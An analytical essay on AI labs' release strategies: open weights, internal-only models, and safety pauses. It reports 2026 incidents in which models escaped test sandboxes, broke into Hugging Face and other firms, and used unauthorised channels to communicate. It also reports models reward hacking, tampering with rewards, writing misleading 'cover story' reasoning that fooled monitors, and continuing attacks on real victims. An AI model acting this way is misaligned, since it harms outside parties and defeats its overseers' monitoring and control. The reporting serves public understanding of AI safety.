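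Anthropic has given up revenue for safety and has also spent heavily to go faster. The race to the top depends on rivals copying its restraint, and the record on that is mixed. OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that month to publish such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes Sam Altman replying, "we will do the same". Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully delivered this access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

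Adopting a framework or working with evaluators is a small burden for a lab compared with delaying a release. OpenAI also paused work on its models in 2026, but largely in response to their behaviour, so it is hard to attribute the pause to Anthropic's example. On its most demanding promise, Anthropic changed its own policy because of competition before it had influenced its competitors' policies.

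Amodei still rejects a complete halt. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too large to give up, and that it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. An earlier version of the RSP partly addressed the second point by tying a pause to test results.

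Amodei agrees with his critics that companies cannot regulate themselves. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have fallen behind their capabilities. This would restore the 2023 rule and apply it to every frontier lab. Calvin's ninth charge was that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

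## The case for publishing model weights

Anthropic's rule that safeguards should keep up with capabilities works only while the developer controls the safeguards. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. Several large companies have published weights anyway because they think people gain more from owning a copy than they lose when the developer can no longer supervise its use.

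### Meta's letter of 2024

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the decision in an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He compared AI with operating systems. The big computer companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but the free system Linux overtook them because so many people could adapt it.

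Zuckerberg's reasons were mostly practical. An organisation with the weights can train the model further on its own records without sending them to another company. It can also run the model on its own machines, which he estimated would cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. No supplier can change or withdraw the model. He was drawing on Meta's experience with Apple, whose control of the iPhone had long limited what Meta could build for it.

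He also thought open models would be safer, because outsiders could examine them for faults, and because governments and large companies, which have far more computing power, could use the same models to hold off smaller attackers.

Zuckerberg was frank about why Meta could afford this, writing that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta sells advertising, and its apps would benefit if outside programmers improved Llama. OpenAI, by contrast, would be giving away its main product if it published its weights. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering explanation from doubters, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to break up a market that others led. Both explanations can be true, and neither refutes his practical points, but they suggest that Meta would publish its weights only as long as it suited the business.

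### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023. The fund paid for its research, so DeepSeek did not have to sell access to its models to survive. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary lead, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning, and that publishing its work helped attract such people. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, the licence let people use R1's answers to train competing models, which Anthropic tries to prevent with its own models.

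Alibaba has a commercial motive for publishing its Qwen models, because it rents out computers that people can run them on. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that people had downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Developers had built over 300,000 models on top of Qwen.

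Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French company Mistral in 2023. It presented its first open model as a step towards an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly". But it also needed revenue, and in early 2024 it sold access to its strongest model, Mistral Large, through a paid API without publishing the weights.

Using open models to avoid depending on a few American companies can mean depending on a few Chinese ones. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch, found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen. This reliance is weaker than a subscriber's, because nobody can switch off the copy that Rakuten already has, but Rakuten might not get the next version if Beijing decided to restrict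 it.

### What researchers can do with the weights

An API gives researchers a model's text, but with the weights they can also record the activity inside the network as it produces that text, change the activity and see what happens. Much of the work on how models reach their answers depends on this access. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Outside testers can also attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use, including retraining, which a company's API would normally block.

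One limit of publishing weights is that nobody can reproduce a model's training from them alone, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Most companies that call their models open source keep the training data to themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and several of them work at Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its strongest models.

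An open model also helped defenders in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Safeguards that can't distinguish investigators from intruders will sometimes block investigators, and defenders with their own copy of a model don't have to ask for an exception.

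### Testing the worst case for gpt-oss

Many developers have tested how often a model refuses dangerous requests before publishing its weights, but some have disclosed less than that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta had released its most advanced Llama models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral offered a filter for users' requests but no tests of dangerous capabilities.

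OpenAI did considerably more for gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. In a Reddit discussion that Willison quotes, Sam Altman had written that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though not all of his colleagues agreed. In July 2025, about a week before the planned launch, he postponed it for more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published the model on 5 August.

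During the delay, OpenAI was dealing with the risk that an attacker could retrain the model, which refusal tests miss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated such an attack. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

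The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused one. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser. Its training material included laboratory instructions in which another model had planted errors for the biology version to find. They trained a second version for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or file to find a hidden string.

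The biology training partly worked. On long questions about making a biological threat, the public version had scored zero because it refused them all, while the retrained version beat the human expert score of about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold, but it did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

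The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon.

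OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High capability in either area. Outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, had examined the method and made 22 recommendations. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

OpenAI's test was a serious attempt to find a reason not to release, and it was more useful than counting refusals. But it measured what one well-equipped team could do in mid-2025, and the weights will still be available to people with better methods. The finding that extra training barely improved a model's hacking may also not hold for later models. A year later, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only continued the later stages of training, according to its model card. The new version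 still more than doubled the old one's scores on exploiting software flaws, an ability that Z.ai wrote had developed "faster than we expected". The comparison is loose, because Z.ai had more resources than most attackers and a stronger base model than gpt-oss.

### What the publisher gives up

A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them or monitor how people use them. OpenAI could catch people misusing GPT-3 through its API, but it has no comparable way to monitor gpt-oss. It cannot ban an abusive gpt-oss user, and if it finds a fault in the model, it can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch.

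Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it on harmless data.

The hardest objection to answer is that published models can be used for hacking. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the change appears in the browser's public code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research organisation's findings, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The victim of such an attack only has to click on a link.

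Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument about speed is stronger. Hugging Face had people who could set up and run a large model during a crisis, and most hospitals don't. Access to a good model helps those who can use it quickly, who will often be the attackers.

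### Marginal risk and staged access

Developers who publish weights reply that critics should compare a new model with what people can already download. If an attacker can get nearly the same help from an existing model, publishing another adds little danger. Specialists call this added danger marginal risk. OpenAI relied on this idea for gpt-oss, finding that on most biology tests some other open model already scored about as well. OpenAI had not retrained those other models for the comparison, which probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added.

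The argument is sound for one release, but it weakens when every developer uses it. Each company can release a model slightly more capable than the last company's and call the increase small. After ten such releases, the total increase may be large. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists. They thought it possible that even small open models would reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. The baseline is also hard to define, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, because two developers can compare the same model with different alternatives and reach different answers.

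A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it through an API or to selected partners first and publishing the weights later if nothing alarming turns up.

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave the model to selected security partners. The model had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough time to repair some flaws, but very little for everyone who runs the repaired software to install the updates. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after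 its release.

### How far open models lag

How much an open release adds also depends on how far it trails the closed models. Researchers usually measure this gap by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The models also attempted a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Each attempt at the attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and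 $85 with the Claude models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 per attempt but didn't get as far. V4-Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, and the testers asked again.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own evaluation of GLM-5.2 and judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

| Published | Source | Ability measured | Lag |
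|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form one trend. A reasonable summary is that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The gap may have grown since, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months. Chinese labs now find it harder to rent advanced chips, and American companies have made it harder to train models on their models' answers. The table counts from the day a closed model reached the public. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for months before it made one generally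 available, so open models trail the best models inside the labs by more than the table shows.

### Publishers that hold back

Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available through an API but not as a download.

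Safety may have played a part, but the business case had also changed. Meta had hoped that Llama would become the standard everyone else built on, but by 2026 developers were downloading Qwen more than ten times as often as Meta's models. Meta therefore had much less to gain from giving its best model away.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing the weights of its largest models. In 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max only through an API. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, within about a week. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without the weights and said that smaller versions would follow. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba, like the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot, had also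 strengthened its model's security after a series of incidents raised concern about open models. The report does not give Alibaba's reason for withholding the weights. Keeping the largest model for paying customers while giving away smaller ones also makes commercial sense for a company whose models are already widely downloaded.

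## The case for keeping the strongest models inside the company

Meta and Alibaba keep the weights of their best models to themselves but still let customers use the models through an API. Some AI researchers think that access should end too, and that only a company's own staff should run its strongest models. The public would get weaker models, or products and discoveries made with the strong ones. Fraudsters can't misuse a model they can't access, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. A company can also watch its own employees more closely than millions of customers, and it can switch a model off without disrupting anyone else's business.

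### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded a company on a strict version of this idea. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. SSI announced that it had "one goal and one product" and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. According to Global Village Space, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until that product existed.

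Hassabis wanted a decade or two of extra time, whereas SSI planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. SSI expected to manage this because it would have no launches to prepare or customers to keep.

Sutskever explained the reasoning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, and that he wanted to "come out only when we are ready, and not before". He also thought SSI's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because other companies spend much of their computing power on answering customers and much of their researchers' time on product features. Patel pointed out that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI had to divide that money among many more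 projects.

By then, though, he was less sure of the plan. When asked whether SSI would still go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe". Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", because people find it very hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, and reading an essay about a powerful AI persuades them far less than watching one work. He thought this applied to AI researchers too, and predicted that companies would become much more paranoid about safety once their systems began to feel powerful.

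Patel also argued that aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't see why superintelligence would be different. Sutskever replied that SSI would release its system gradually under any plan, and that the only question was what to release first. He pictured the first system as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and has to learn each job by doing it. If so, some of the system's abilities would develop only after its release, and SSI could not finish checking them beforehand.

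SSI's insulation from commercial pressure also has limits. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* put SSI's reported funding at $8 billion by October 2026, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, had said a first language model was days away. Globes also called the company's operations a mystery, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety at SSI is ahead of capabilities.

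### The staff debate of November 2026

By late 2026, people inside companies that sell their models were also considering keeping the strongest ones internal. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new models at all.

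The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating for rewards in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safeguards. The companies have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the newest internal models show less of it, and researchers said some had produced misleading "cover story" versions for the monitors. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

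Mills's sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how common each view is. Several employees also said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources told Mills that the models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. This is a good reason not to sell them, but it is also a reason not to let thousands of copies work on the company's own code, which weakens the case for internal use. If the models really are that hard to control, the employees who want training to stop have the more consistent position.

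### Model 2

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model available to vetted customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company had no plans to release it. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, autonomous agent work and data generation. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos model.

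Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't plan to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. It did not present keeping Model 2 internal as a safety measure. So a company can have a powerful internal-only model without having decided that the public should never have it.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would misbehave in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was relying more on Model 2 than on earlier models but was less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities.

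### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Whether internal use is safer depends on whether an unreleased model stays contained. In July 2026 OpenAI's did not.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the classifiers that block such activity in its public products. The models ran in an isolated environment that let them install software packages but was meant to keep them off the internet. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had broken out of its research environment and into Hugging Face's live systems, where they took solutions to the test. That day, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, described this as attacking another company to cheat on an exam. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that the models also got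 into the systems of another company, Modal Labs.

A month later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which attributed the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company kept for internal use. The models had also communicated with one another through channels they had no permission to use. OpenAI concluded that their actions were misaligned with the tasks it had given them. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in to investigate, attributed the behaviour to a drive for high scores and did not find a longer-term scheme.

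### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three break-ins. In August, while collecting records for the evaluator METR, they found a fourth, from January, that their automated search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

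All four cases were capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Claude was told in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

| Model | What it reached | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside parties' systems | Broke in after it could not abort the task |
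| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared its name with the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and a security firm's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it recognised that the target was real |

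A company can hardly claim to be containing a model if it learns months later which systems the model has accessed. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the test set-up and took some comfort from the fact that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined, had stopped on its own. By September it had changed its mind, after rerunning the models from various points in the original records, sometimes with edited evidence. The internal research model did not stop in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the edits made it clearer that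 real people could be harmed, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It also conceded that it should not have used Claude's written reasoning to make strong claims about what Claude believed. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they did.

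The company then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation, so their results may not be a good predictor of how they would behave on the real internet.

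Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. A new system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### More incidents over the summer

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a case in which testers had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Mythos 5.

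Meta and Google confirmed that their models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions, and the company then suspended some training, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. A few days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that systems under test had browsed the websites of US federal agencies without authorisation and tried to hack one of them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company for taking too long to report a June intrusion into a public health portal.

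A defender of internal use could fairly reply that nearly all of these incidents happened during tests, and that a lab planning to release its models has to run the same tests, so the incidents don't show that release is safer. But they do show that a model can run with fewer safeguards inside a company than outside it. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three cases it studied most closely. It had removed those protections for the tests, which no customer could have done.

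### Pauses and monitoring

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved.

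Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited Astra's hacking ability. But according to Axios, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

The change in monitoring may matter more than the brief pause. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use of tools. Because the monitoring now covers more activity, the extra 20 per cent of computing is a considerable expense.

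The speed of the response is harder to judge. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, so the response could take up to an hour. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

Anthropic's newer classifier blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic suggested in mid-August that it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require one. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

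The same post describes an experiment that shows why the danger begins before anyone decides on a release. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that had flaws a model could exploit to earn a reward without doing the work. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get better scores. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's production models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. But in a month-long review that spring, the company had also found problems of some kind in more than 10 per cent of the tasks it was using for training.

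Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### The gap between internal and public models

If a company did manage to contain its strongest model, it would have abilities that nobody else had and that perhaps few people knew about. In April 2026, Hassabis said the public was only three to six months behind the labs. Under an internal-only policy, that lag could grow indefinitely.

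Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* called decisions about who gets access to frontier models "a new form of power" and said it was deeply uncomfortable for a private company to hold so much of it. That power could also grow without any further decision, because companies use their internal models to build better ones. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 to write code and produce data. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if other labs slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would probably reach AGI first. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, but this only slightly delays that advantage.

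Keeping the strongest models inside the company would also give society less chance to prepare. This concern moved Sutskever towards gradual release, and OpenAI cites it in favour of iterative deployment. Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had just been breached by an internal OpenAI model, argued in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and that every defender should have broad access to AI.

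One reply is that the public can benefit from a model without using it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which other mathematicians can now read without access to the model. The proof also gave the public a fair idea of what unreleased models can do. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes a broader approach, in which companies sell products for science or office work that draw on a strong model without offering its full abilities. This would spread some of the benefits, but the company would choose which problems the model worked on, and a published proof doesn't help a hospital defend its computers.

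Companies can also describe a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation of the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. Such openness does more to reduce secrecy than to limit a company's power, because people who learn that a company has a stronger model still have no say in what it does with it. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for the public to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

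Releasing the strongest models would close the gap, but it would also give hackers abilities that worry the companies' own staff. Not building the models would close the gap too. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems, because a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies agreed at least that no single lab could slow down by itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition they signed that summer, cited "intense competitive pressure" and asked the US government to support an international system able to slow development.

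## Do a lab's origins explain how fast it releases?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* blamed competition for the speed of AI development. Another explanation is that each lab's early work shaped how quickly it releases. DeepMind started with Go and protein folding, where a system is finished once it wins or matches the measured answer, so it learned to wait until a system was finished. OpenAI and Anthropic made their names with language models, which are never finished in that sense, so they learned to release first and fix problems later.

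A testable version of the claim is that labs that began with closed, scorable problems should release later, and to fewer people at first, than labs that began with products or general language models. A lab's release habits should also persist if its owner, rivals or finances change. If they don't, its early work was probably not the cause.

### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay a former DeepMind employee wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, argues that a lab that judges itself by papers in top journals is unlikely to spend heavily on a project with no obvious route to publication in *Nature*. Nobody solved anything with GPT-3 in the way that DeepMind solved Go. OpenAI's researchers didn't know how long they would have to train the model before it counted as a success, and question-answering tests didn't capture how strange it was to use. Few of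 its builders came from elite academic machine learning. OpenAI was also taking a large gamble, because in 2019 nobody could be sure that training a model to predict the next word across the internet would produce such abilities.

DeepMind's hiring reinforced this preference. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there, recalled in Smith (2023), *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, that the lab had asked senior researchers to "replicate an academic setting within industry".

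This is good evidence that early successes shaped what DeepMind worked on, but weaker evidence that they shaped its release decisions. According to the essay, DeepMind clearly had the ability to build and serve large language models. By 2022 it had built several, including the chatbot Sparrow, which it kept private.

### Google before and after the merger

Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng founded Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, inside Google in 2011. Its researchers worked closely with product teams and helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google owned both labs and kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, almost as private as DeepMind kept Sparrow, even though the labs had very different backgrounds. If a lab's origins explained how fast it releases, Brain should have been quick to release.

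Both also changed course after ChatGPT. *Google DeepMind After the Merger*, a blog history of the lab, mentions several accounts of a "code red" inside Google. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March anyway. Seven months earlier, it had let people who signed up talk to LaMDA about dogs. Its researchers' backgrounds had not changed in those seven months, but a rival now had a hit product.

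Bard came before the merger of Brain and DeepMind, so the merger can't explain the hurry, but it did draw DeepMind into it. On 20 April, Alba and Love (2023) reported the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. In a memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis told his staff that they needed "greater speed" and simpler decisions. He also added a vice-president of product to his leadership team.

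Gemini 1.0 followed on 6 December. Google's demonstration video made an edited sequence look like a live conversation. In February 2024 the company paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it had drawn racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Neither episode suggests that Google tested the system until it understood it.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it put the model into its search engine on the first day. Earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach its most widely used products, according to Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, told reporters that Gemini had set "quite a new pace". He is also an author of DeepMind's 2013 Atari paper, and his background in games research didn't make him slow to release. In August 2026 he took over the daily running of Google DeepMind from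 Hassabis and began reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

Google's release speed in 2026 differed between its model lines. It released four models in its small, cheap Flash line in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, never appeared, though Pichai had promised it for June. Google discarded internal candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash, and by the end of September it had given up on the model. A lab that was cautious by temperament would probably have held back both lines.

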